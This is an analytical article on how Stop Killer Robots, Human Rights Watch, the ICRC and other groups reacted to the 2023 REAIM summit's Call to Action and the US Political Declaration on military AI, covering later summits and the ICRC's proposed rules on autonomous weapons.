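# Civil society reactions to the 2023 REAIM summit on military AI: Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC

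## The summit in The Hague and the documents it produced

The summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM) was an international conference on how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). The Netherlands hosted it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. It ended with a non-binding Call to Action, which 57 governments endorsed. On the second day, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Two advocacy groups, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, criticised these results and wanted governments to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also pressed for binding rules, but described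 the summit as a sign of political interest. Two more REAIM summits followed, in Seoul in 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in 2026.

### Who met in The Hague

In a letter of June 2023, foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra and defence minister Kajsa Ollongren traced the summit to a request the Dutch parliament made in a motion of April 2019. The letter is part of the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the lower house's file on international security. The Government of the Netherlands' *About REAIM 2023* lists the summit's aims as moving responsible military AI up the political agenda, getting a wide range of participants working on next steps, and sharing knowledge, but does not include negotiating rules.

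The summit's subject was deliberately broad, with sessions on data analysis, cyber defence, drone swarms and nuclear command as well as autonomous weapons. It gave diplomats a forum to discuss military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons. The researcher Vincent Boulanin observes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that for a decade diplomats had discussed military AI almost entirely as a question of such weapons.

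The ministers reported that about 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part and that 80 governments sent delegations. Boulanin, who attended, puts the number at 2,500. The UN expert meetings on autonomous weapons are far smaller, usually drawing about 200 people, mostly government officials.

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* describes two separate strands of the summit. Companies, academics, officials and campaigners met in open panels over both days, where the ICRC and Amnesty International presented their positions on autonomous weapons. Government representatives, many of them ministers, held a closed meeting on the second day. Companies also showed their products in an exhibition space. Some civil society participants thought that this display by arms producers lent legitimacy to the military use of AI.

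The organisers did not invite Russia, because of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*, Reuters). Ukraine did not attend either.

### The Call to Action

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* is four pages long, with a short preamble and 25 numbered paragraphs. It creates no legal obligations and provides for no reporting or enforcement. The preamble invites industry, research institutions and international organisations to support it alongside states.

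Paragraphs 1 to 16 list what the endorsers jointly recognise. They accept that they cannot fully foresee the consequences of military AI. They note that a state which adopts AI too slowly may fall behind militarily, while one that adopts it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. Other paragraphs concern data quality, personnel training and the need for human oversight. The firmest wording on the human role is in paragraph 6, where the endorsers promise to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions".

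The second part, paragraphs 17 to 25, contains the call to action. The endorsers commit to continuing an international dialogue. They invite states to build knowledge and to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles, and they ask researchers to study how people and machines work together. They also ask companies to share good practice, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Just Security described the result as "relatively unspecific regarding concrete measures", but politically significant because so many states had agreed to keep the subject on the agenda.

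Hoekstra also announced a Global Commission on military AI. The Dutch government said the commission would clarify how to define military AI, determine how states could develop and deploy it responsibly, and set out the conditions for governing it effectively. The commission was a separate initiative of the hosts, and none of the Call's 25 paragraphs mentions it, although Boulanin calls it the key element of the Call. In June the ministers were still working out its membership and mandate with South Korea. Boulanin notes that by December 2023 they had published neither a list of members nor a programme of work.

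Sources differ on the number of endorsers. The official list of the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Palestine. The ministers rounded this to "almost 60" in an April 2023 parliamentary exchange, *Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Hammelburg, Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2023), and to "more than 50" in the June letter.

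The press figures are harder to reconcile with the list. Sterling reported more than 60 signatories on the day, and Courthouse News reported 60, with another twenty attending states that had not signed. Boulanin writes that the organisers circulated the final text very late and listed states as endorsers unless they opted out. This may explain the gap, since a count made on the closing day could have included delegations whose governments later declined, but that is only an inference. The opt-out procedure also makes a name on the list weaker evidence of conviction than a signature would be.

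India, Brazil and South Africa came to The Hague but did not endorse the Call. Israel did not endorse it either. According to Boulanin, some state representatives complained that only a limited group of mainly Western states had taken part in the drafting. But the ministers said in June that they had consulted countries from every region over a year and a half, and had also drawn on talks with companies, academics and civil society.

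The hosts' main success was getting both the United States and China to attend, but Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that neither country joined the declaration of the later A Coruña summit.

### The US Political Declaration

Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, presented the American text on 16 February. It grew out of existing US policy. The Department of Defense had adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and NATO adopted similar ones in 2021. The State Department was now offering a version for other states to endorse.

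The February text consists of 12 non-binding guidelines, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces. Under the first four, states should:

- take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use military AI consistently with international law;
- keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons;
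- have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence applications, including weapons;
- adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible use.

Most of the other guidelines are closer to engineering and management. They cover unintended bias, auditable methods and documentation, operator training, well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The last guideline is that states should continue their discussions.

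The guideline that drew the most attention is that personnel should exercise appropriate care, "including appropriate levels of human judgment", when they develop, deploy and use military AI. This wording matches the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, updated in January 2023. None of the guidelines specifies what level is appropriate. Campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which would require a person to have a real say over the use of force. But Hoekstra and Ollongren pointed out in their April answers to Hammelburg that states have not agreed on what that term means either.

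No other state had publicly endorsed the US text when it appeared. To win support, the State Department negotiated a revised version, and on 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it, according to *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023). Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had worked on the text. The total reached 47 later that month, according to *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), and 54 by March 2024, according to *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024).

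The revised text has ten measures instead of 12 and no longer includes the nuclear guideline. Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, explains that many of the states involved did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to limits on them. The drafters also moved the pledge to continue discussions from the numbered measures to a list of commitments at the end, though Depp mistakenly writes that they abandoned it.

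Some of the new wording is stricter. Developers' methods and data sources must now be transparent to a state's own defence personnel as well as auditable, and training should counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But the revised measure replaces the phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment with a call for "appropriate care", which makes the text less specific on the point that mattered most to the campaigners.

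The Call to Action and the US Political Declaration are separate documents, and neither refers to the other. They are easy to confuse because both appeared on the same day at the same event, and journalists often reported reactions to them together. In Sterling's article, for example, Human Rights Watch's demand that the United States define "appropriate" concerns the American text, while Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, criticises both texts in a single sentence.

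### The older argument over autonomous weapons

These reactions grew out of a dispute that began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular types of weapon, and states can add new protocols to it. After some informal meetings, the member states decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons. The group produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but made little progress after that.

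The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block any decision. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, reports that a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument and that the consensus requirement had for years led to modest outcomes. The United States was among those opposed, holding that existing law was adequate and that the group should give guidance on applying it. States also disagreed on whether to define autonomous weapons before regulating them, and on whether ethical concerns should count alongside international humanitarian law (IHL), which protects civilians and limits how parties to a conflict may fight.

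The two-tier approach had the broadest support of any proposal. States would prohibit some autonomous weapons, such as those that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, and regulate the rest through limits on their design and use. The approach appeals to governments that want some autonomous weapons but not all, as the Dutch government did. The GGE discussed it in 2022 but failed to find enough common ground.

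Some governments and campaigners therefore looked for ways to bypass the group. In October 2022, 70 states, including the Netherlands, made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament. (The statement is dated 21 October, though the Dutch ministers placed it in September.) It did not open negotiations, but it showed that many states could speak jointly outside Geneva. On 6 February 2023, nine days before the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for internationally agreed limits on these weapons.

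States had left blocked forums before. They negotiated the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at independent conferences, and the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons through the General Assembly, where a majority vote is enough. The drawback is that states that oppose a treaty can stay out of it.

Unlike a political declaration, a treaty or a protocol to an existing one is legally binding. Once a state has joined and the treaty or protocol is in force, a breach violates international law, and other parties can hold the state responsible. A political declaration creates expectations and perhaps embarrassment, but governments can endorse one without ratification and abandon it without breaking the law. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the US Political Declaration neither changes the endorsers' existing obligations nor adds new ones.

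Lauren Sanders, a researcher at the University of Queensland, told Courthouse News that treaties are difficult to update and that AI moves quickly between civilian and military uses, so other kinds of restriction might work better. Non-binding texts can also gain support quickly, as the US text did when it went from first draft to 47 endorsers in nine months. Dorsey objected that states could develop whatever they liked provided they called it responsible. "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" she asked in Sterling's report.

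### The three organisations

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch, which investigates and publicises human rights abuses, helped found it in 2012. That same year it published *Losing Humanity*, an early report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The two organisations make their own statements, but their reactions to the summit are not independent, because they share a goal. Both judged the documents from The Hague largely by whether they brought a treaty closer.

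The ICRC is not a member of the coalition. It began as a private Swiss association, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, give it specific tasks in wartime, such as visiting prisoners of war. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, which governments helped to adopt, also make it responsible for preparing developments in IHL, so proposing new rules for weapons is part of the work states have asked it to do. It depends on access to armies and detainees on all sides of a conflict, and generally prefers confidential persuasion to public criticism of particular governments.

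## What Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch objected to

### The campaign's statement on both texts

Stop Killer Robots responded to the two documents together in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration as international momentum for new Treaty* (2023). Most of the statement is about the US declaration. Only one paragraph deals with the Call to Action, and every criticism in it applies to both texts. The campaign wrote that they offered "vague and incoherent visions" of responsible military AI and did not make clear what rules or limits the technology needed. It said that they lacked political vision and resisted the growing movement towards a treaty. It also objected to the governments releasing them at the summit's closing ceremony.

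The technology news site Gizmodo quoted the campaign's phrase as "vague and incorrect vision" and applied it to the Call alone. "Incorrect" is probably a misquotation, since the campaign's own page uses "incoherent" and two Human Rights Watch staff members quoted the phrase with that word a month later.

The campaign had a longer list of objections to the US declaration. It said the declaration did not prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, recognise any need to ban systems that target people, or specify limits on where, for how long or on what scale a weapon may operate. It also said the text did not express the need for systems to be predictable, reliable and traceable. This last objection is weaker than the others, because the guidelines did call for auditable methods and for testing throughout a system's life.

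The campaign also accused Washington of retreating from its own position. Ousman Noor, the campaign's government relations manager, called the US declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The United States had earlier submitted a written proposal in the UN talks with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which accepted that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The campaign did not name this proposal, but it is probably a six-nation paper of 2022 on principles and good practices, which the news site Breaking Defense raised in written questions to the State Department (2023). The US declaration contains no prohibitions. But it covers all military AI, while the six-nation paper concerned only autonomous weapons, so the omission does not prove that Washington had abandoned its earlier view.

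Just Security considered the US declaration more specific and more ambitious than the Call. The campaign still criticized the declaration more harshly, apparently because it judged both documents by how far they fell short of a treaty. The United States was a major investor in autonomous weapons and had long opposed negotiating such a treaty.

### Human Rights Watch's reasoning

On 14 February 2023, the day before the summit opened, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published a review of the US Defense Department's new directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which reappeared in the US declaration. The reviewers pointed out that the directive doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

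They also found gaps in the procedure. Senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the department can waive these reviews "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet required such a review. The directive does not apply to the CIA or to police forces, and it allows exports.

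The Pentagon had deleted several references to "control" that were in the previous version, from 2012. An official told a civil society briefing that the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment. The reviewers wanted to keep it because control includes the physical ability to act as well as judgment. For example, an operator might realise that an attack is wrong but have no means of stopping it.

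The reviewers did credit the directive with some improvements, such as a requirement to design weapons so that they complete their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time. Their basic objection was that the directive tries to reduce the risk of failure but does not rule out any type of weapon. They wanted states to:

- prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
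- prohibit autonomous weapons that target people;
- adopt positive obligations to ensure that people keep meaningful control over all other autonomous weapons.

These elements, which the two organisations had proposed for a treaty, would also work as national law. They follow the two-tier approach.

This reasoning explains the organisation's reaction on 16 February, which was to the US declaration alone. Mary Wareham, its arms advocacy director, wrote that this was not the time "to tinker with flawed political declarations". Although the plural could suggest that she also meant the Call, she called the American text "flawed" in another tweet that day, reproduced in Gizmodo's short item *Human Rights Watch*, and complained that Washington had opposed new law for a decade. Human Rights Watch's challenge to define "appropriate", which Sterling reported, was also addressed to the United States.

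Human Rights Watch criticised the Call by name less than three weeks later. In its *Statement to Convention on Conventional Weapons GGE Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), delivered in Geneva, Wareham expressed disappointment that neither the Dutch nor the American initiative addressed the need for new international law. She said that both accepted the continued development of autonomous weapons as long as it complied with existing law, processes and ethical principles, and she feared that they could encourage more investment in these weapons. She argued that voluntary measures appeal to governments that oppose new law but want to be seen to be "doing something".

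Wareham and her colleague Bonnie Docherty made the same case in a March 2023 Just Security article, *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. They contrasted the two texts with a communiqué in which Latin American and Caribbean states called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty.

Much of the March criticism came from the February review. The reviewers had written that the directive facilitates the development of autonomous weapons as long as that development complies with existing law, departmental processes and ethical principles. The International Human Rights Clinic had added in its summary that the directive could facilitate development instead of creating adequate controls. In March, Human Rights Watch applied both sentences, with small changes, to the Dutch and American texts together. They fit the US declaration, which grew out of Pentagon policy, but they fit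 the Call less well because it contains no review process or list of ethical principles and does not discuss weapons.

### The charges and the wording of the Call

The Call to Action, which the Government of the Netherlands published in full, does not contain the words "weapon", "autonomous", "prohibit", "treaty" or "control". It refers to international law in general terms but does not name international humanitarian law. The only restrictions it mentions are on companies' proprietary information, in paragraph 23.

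The summit's call to action uses mild verbs. Seven of the first 16 paragraphs begin with "We recognise", and most of the others begin with similar phrases, such as "We acknowledge" or "We stress". In the second part, four of the nine paragraphs begin with "We invite", and in most of the rest the endorsers welcome, support or encourage what others do. The text never uses "must", and it uses "should" only in passages on how to handle data and on what military personnel ought to understand about the systems they use.

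In paragraph 6, states promise to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. This does not commit them to having humans make those decisions, which is what the campaigners demand. A commander could accept full responsibility for launching a weapon that then chooses its own targets, so a state could keep the promise while using the weapons that the campaign wants to ban.

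In paragraph 12, the endorsers reiterate the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" but do not say what counts as appropriate. Human Rights Watch criticized the Pentagon's directive for the same omission. The endorsers add that one should bear in mind people's limited time and capacities, which could be a warning against systems too fast for anyone to supervise or a reason to expect less of the supervisors.

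Docherty and Wareham quoted from paragraph 8, on the dangers of adopting AI too late or too early. This passage comes closest to supporting the fear of more investment because it gives governments a reason to hurry. But it also gives them a reason to test first, and recommends exchanging lessons on reducing risks. Human Rights Watch said only that the initiatives "could" increase investment, and offered no evidence that the Call had done so.

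Paragraph 19, which invites states to develop national strategies and principles, sets no deadline or minimum content. In *Inaugural Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, a commentary for the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, Wichuta Teeratanabodee (2023) doubted that inviting states to act was strong enough, given the urgency. The endorsers could have made the Call more concrete, without making it binding, by agreeing to draw up national or regional plans and to review progress at the next summit.

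The Call's firmest commitment is in paragraph 17, where the endorsers say they "are committed to continuing the global dialogue" on responsible military AI. They also agree to promote the exchange of good practices and support research. A state could fulfil most of the Call by attending the next summit, sharing some lessons and paying for a few studies.

The charges that the text is vague and sets no rules or limits are therefore correct. Teeratanabodee, who was much more sympathetic to the summit, also called the text "broad and ambiguous", and attributed this partly to its scope. Military AI includes logistics software as well as "killer robots", and the same rules will not suit both.

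The charge that the Call resisted a treaty is harder to support. The Call does not reject new law, endorse existing law as sufficient, or tell states where to negotiate. The Dutch government itself favoured banning some autonomous weapons. The campaign's argument has to be about the Call's effects, since a text that so many governments can endorse without giving anything up may take attention away from a treaty. Just Security wrote that it was unresolved whether states seeking a ban would see the summit's work as a help or a risk, and noted that Austria, Brazil and South Africa had not endorsed the Call.

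### The dispute over the drafting

On procedure, the campaign objected that participants could not engage with either document in substance because both were released at the closing ceremony. Teeratanabodee went further and wrote that companies and civil society had taken no part in discussing or drafting the Call, although the Call repeatedly stressed the importance of involving them. Companies could have advised on whether plans were feasible, and non-governmental organisations could have raised human rights concerns that officials might miss. The commentary recommended that both help draft the next text.

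The Dutch ministers, however, said in a June 2023 letter, published by the Tweede Kamer, that talks with civil society had contributed to the text. But Just Security's description of the preparations lists regional consultations among states, exchanges with industry and an interdisciplinary expert workshop, with no separate round for civil society.

These accounts are compatible, because officials can listen to campaigners and still write the text without them. The ministers did not claim that any outside organisation had seen a draft, and they did not name the groups they had talked to or say what had changed as a result. Boulanin reported that even governments received the final version very late, so campaigners probably did not have a proper chance to comment on it.

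Campaigners could argue their case publicly at the summit, but only governments could negotiate the document. According to the ministers, outside organisations ran most of the more than 45 breakout sessions, and one of the topics was AI in autonomous weapons.

### Safe Ground and Amnesty International

Other organisations shared the aim of a treaty but differed in tone. Safe Ground, an Australian group that opposes autonomous weapons, said that the summit had "missed an opportunity" to discuss them adequately. It correctly noted that the Call did not mention such weapons or any prohibitions on them, according to Gizmodo's *Australian rights group calls the summit a ‘missed opportunity’*. It said that discussions of responsible AI were important, but that international law on autonomous weapons and clear national policies were also needed.

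Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, was more hopeful about the other participants. In The Hague, she called for legally binding rules to ensure meaningful human control over the use of force. Yet she told Bloomberg that industry, and she thought the military too, understood that such control would make an automated system stronger. People might set the threshold differently, she said, but there was "a common feeling that this is the right entry point".

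The Call omitted this common ground, referring to responsibility and oversight but not to control. Callamard also thought the war in Ukraine had too much influence on the discussion. "Because of Ukraine, everyone here thinks of themselves as the good guy," she said, and warned that countries can change.

Amnesty is a founding member of Stop Killer Robots, so her remarks are not a rival position. A week later, in Amnesty's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023), she supported the Latin American and Caribbean call for binding rules and welcomed the decision to pursue them outside the CCW as well.

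### How the case widened after 2023

Stop Killer Robots repeated its main objection before the Seoul summit of September 2024, writing in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that the two texts from The Hague "fell woefully short" of calling for negotiations on new law. It also raised a new subject, decision support systems, which analyse data and suggest targets or courses of action but leave the formal decision to a person. The campaign cited reports that Israel had used one in Gaza to suggest people to strike, and that the United States had used them in Iraq and Syria to identify objects for targeting. It argued that there was little point in discussing responsible AI unless states were willing to say whether such practices were acceptable.

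The campaign also objected to the role of companies. It described REAIM as "also an industry event", with an exhibition of military technology and companies taking part that had a vested interest in the technology's wider adoption. Some participants had already complained about the exhibition in The Hague, but the campaign's February 2023 statement had not mentioned it.

At the A Coruña summit in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked for "laws – not guidelines". It pointed out that neither the Call nor the document agreed in Seoul had set binding rules or recommended new ones. Elizabeth Minor, its head of policy, said that protecting civilians must come before arms developers' profits. She wanted the military AI discussed at REAIM to face the same legal scrutiny as autonomous weapons, and warned that battlefield technologies often spread to policing and border control.

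Human Rights Watch set out the fullest version of this wider case in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions in June. The briefing dealt with software that supports decisions on the use of force, not with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states had put safeguards in place. These would include reliable data, traceable systems and human control that takes account of how much information a person can process.

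The briefing gives three reasons for concern: armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it, attacks happen at a speed and scale that leave too little time for the precautions IHL requires, and people tend to trust AI output even when it is wrong. The main example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military reportedly used to nominate tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. According to reporting by +972 Magazine, which Human Rights Watch cites, officers spent about 20 seconds on each nomination, often checking only that the target was male.

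The treaty on autonomous weapons that the campaigners wanted in 2023 might not have covered Lavender, because a person approved each target. The summit's broader agenda did include such software, and in paragraph 6 of the Call the endorsers noted that AI can "shape and impact decision making". But their promise in that paragraph to keep humans responsible would not have helped much either, because an officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds is still formally responsible for it, even if they used little judgment.

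Human Rights Watch also addressed the problem of time, which paragraph 12 of the Call had left ambiguous. It argued that an army that chooses a faster method of attack cannot then use lack of time to excuse a failure to take feasible precautions.

The briefing is somewhat less critical of the summits than Wareham was in 2023. It credits REAIM and similar initiatives with raising awareness and identifying shared concerns, but criticises their "high-level and abstract language of 'responsibility'", which could obscure both states' existing obligations and the need for new ones. In 2023 the organisation had complained mainly that the Call did not lead to new law, and the briefing adds the concern that such texts could weaken existing law by replacing precise duties with a vaguer term.

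By 2026 the two organisations were also less insistent on leaving the CCW. In March 2023 Wareham had called it a "convenient talk shop" and urged states to find another forum, and in 2024 the campaign had asked the General Assembly to start negotiations. In August 2026, however, Stop Killer Robots asked the CCW's own review conference to start them that November (*Taking the next step, protecting humanity*, 2026). On 1 September Docherty spoke to the Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva and welcomed its draft text, which combined prohibitions with regulations, as "a valuable framework" (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026).

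## What the Red Cross asked for and how it judged the summit

The ICRC reached its position on a treaty later than the campaigners did. It first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011. From 2015 it urged states to agree on limits, but left open whether the limits should be law, policy or shared practice. In a position paper of 12 May 2021, the ICRC (2021) concluded that the limits had to be law.

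The paper describes autonomous weapons as "weapons that fire themselves". Their sensors compare the surroundings with a target profile, a general description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle, and the weapon strikes when it detects a match. The person who activates the weapon therefore doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. This definition covers landmines and guns that defend warships against missiles, so the ICRC does not propose to ban all autonomous weapons.

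The user's lack of knowledge matters because IHL places its duties on people. Those who plan an attack must direct it only at military targets, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC argues that a commander must make these judgements when the weapon is activated, for every strike it might carry out. The ICRC's proposed rules are meant to keep the possible strikes few enough for a person to judge each one.

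### Two prohibitions and a set of limits

The ICRC wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Customary IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. The ICRC likens using an unpredictable autonomous weapon to "blind firing". It is especially worried about machine learning because people often cannot explain how such software reaches its output, which also makes it harder to hold anyone to account. The prohibition would largely spell out existing law, and its main benefit would be to settle which weapons that law covers.

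The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, a proposal that goes further beyond existing law. Its ethical reason is that machines have no moral agency. If a sensor and software determine who dies, nobody has deliberated about that death, and nobody can choose to hold fire when the law would allow an attack.

The legal reason is that a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, but sensors may not distinguish someone laying down a rifle from someone about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium regard it as surrender and the United States and Canada as a request to talk. A civilian's status can also depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to help the enemy loses protection from attack while doing so, but one who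 steals them for personal gain keeps it.

The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous attacks on people would not carry a significant risk of violations, though it does not say that every such attack would be illegal. States could reasonably dispute that judgement, which is one reason why the ICRC wants a treaty to set the prohibition. The prohibition would still leave the crews of tanks, fighter jets and warships exposed. These machines would remain permissible targets because the weapon would be responding to them rather than to the people inside.

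For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC recommends a combination of limits:

- **Targets:** only objects that are military by nature, such as radars, missiles and tanks. A bus carrying troops is a lawful target only while it is being used in that way, and may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.
- **Duration and area:** the longer a weapon operates and the wider its range, the more likely it is that circumstances will change after launch.
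- **Scale:** each additional strike is another outcome that the commander has to foresee.
- **Situation:** only places without civilians or civilian objects, because a civilian car might trigger the weapon and people near a real target might be hurt.
- **Supervision:** a person should be able to watch the weapon and deactivate it in time, since IHL requires attackers to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The later paper adds that where this is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

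Armed forces already observe most of these limits. According to the ICRC, they use autonomous weapons mainly against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians and under supervision. This suggests the limits are workable, but the ICRC sees armies and manufacturers moving towards more kinds of target, larger areas and less supervision.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC replies that this is the wrong comparison, because people are responsible in either case. It instead compares people using weapons against targets they have chosen with people using weapons against targets they have not chosen, and concludes that the second practice makes every existing difficulty worse. The point about responsibility is sound, but the ICRC bases its conclusion on how the weapons work, and its 2021 paper offers no data on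 civilian harm to support it.

### The rules applied to one weapon

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. For one hour, it can attack one military radar of a particular type within an uninhabited stretch of desert. An operator watches and can call it off.

The ICRC's rules would allow this because a military radar is a military objective by nature, the time, area and number of strikes are limited, there are no civilians, and someone is supervising. The commander would still need to know whether a civilian radar could match the profile and whether the enemy could deceive the sensors. If jamming might cut the operator's link, the munition would also need a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

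Now suppose the army changes only the target profile, to a person carrying a rifle. The ICRC would prohibit this weapon, even though the desert is still empty of civilians. An enemy soldier could be wounded or try to surrender after launch and still match the profile. The operator might notice in time, but the ICRC's prohibition makes no exception for supervised weapons, and its ethical objection would remain because the machine would still select the person.

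Finally, suppose the munition initially searches for radars but learns new targets in flight. It might learn to associate trucks with radars and begin attacking trucks, including one carrying a fleeing family. The commander could not have assessed that strike at launch, and the army's lawyers reviewed a weapon that behaved differently. The ICRC would prohibit this version as unpredictable, even if it hit only radars on a particular day.

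The rules are less clear about munitions whose machine-learning software stays fixed after training. In May 2023 the ICRC said that the prohibition would "perhaps" extend to weapons controlled by machine learning in general, and the later legal paper says only that such weapons are likely to be unpredictable. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the recommendations, the debate would turn to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable".

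### How this compares with the campaigners' demands

Like the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots want two prohibitions, with regulation of the remaining weapons. Their prohibition on targeting people is essentially the same as the ICRC's, but the other prohibition differs. The campaigners' version would ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, while the ICRC's depends on whether people can understand and predict a weapon's effects.

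The two tests would often lead to the same result, since nobody can control a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. But a weapon could be predictable and still act too fast for anyone to intervene. The campaigners might want it banned for lack of control, whereas the ICRC would probably want to restrict where, when and against what an army could use it. The ICRC's test avoids a term that states have not agreed how to define, although "sufficiently" predictable also needs a definition.

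Some of the apparent disagreement is only about vocabulary. In an article on the Costa Rica conference, Human Rights Watch (2023) described autonomous weapons systems as weapons that operate without meaningful human control, so the term as it uses it already implies something unacceptable. The ICRC defines the term to include weapons it is willing to accept.

Article 36, a British advocacy group, welcomed the ICRC's call for new law and the structure of its rules (Article 36, *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*). Scharre considered the ICRC's position nuanced, with elements drawn from both the advocacy groups, some of which had sought a total ban, and the US government, which stressed compliance with existing law.

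### What the ICRC said about the summit

The ICRC presented its position on autonomous weapons at a panel in The Hague. It does not appear to have published any assessment of the Call to Action, so the campaigners' complaints about the text cannot be attributed to the ICRC.

The ICRC's two known remarks about the summit are brief and positive. In March, the ICRC (2023) told the Group of Governmental Experts that several initiatives showed "increasing international attention" to the concerns about autonomous weapons, and it listed REAIM among them, alongside the statement by 70 states at the UN and a conference planned in Luxembourg. In May, the ICRC wrote in *Autonomous weapons* (2023) that REAIM and the Luxembourg conference had "demonstrated the appetite for political action".

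Both remarks are about the meeting, not what governments agreed there. They also present the summit as progress on autonomous weapons, which is generous since the Call does not mention weapons. The ICRC may have been reluctant to criticise governments it wanted to persuade. It also had a principled reason to be mild, because its 2021 paper said that political declarations and technical standards could complement a treaty.

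The ICRC was much warmer about a conference on autonomous weapons held in Costa Rica on 23 and 24 February 2023, a week after the summit. It was the first regional meeting of governments on the subject. The Costa Rican government organised it with FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation. According to Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, nearly every Latin American and Caribbean state took part, and 13 other states observed.

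The participants adopted the Belén Communiqué, which committed them to promoting "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument" containing prohibitions and regulations. Most sources give the number of endorsing states as 33, though the ICRC's May statement gives 32. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* notes that the communiqué set no roadmap but brought in Caribbean states outside the CCW. Neither the communiqué nor the Call was binding, but only the communiqué named a treaty as the goal. The State Department responded that it was still not the right time to start negotiating one.

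In her message to the conference, *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, the ICRC's president, Spoljaric Egger (2023), urged the governments to make a strong regional commitment to a treaty. She praised the region's part in earlier agreements, including its help in stopping the CCW from adopting weaker standards that would have undermined the ban on cluster munitions. In March, after listing initiatives, the ICRC welcomed the communiqué "in particular" and quoted its call for a treaty. At the Luxembourg conference in April, the president commended Costa Rica again and did not mention REAIM (Spoljaric, 2023).

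### The objection to the Geneva formula

The ICRC's sharpest criticism that spring was of the Group of Governmental Experts. At its session of 15 to 19 May 2023, the group agreed that no one may use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". The ICRC replied that this "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks".

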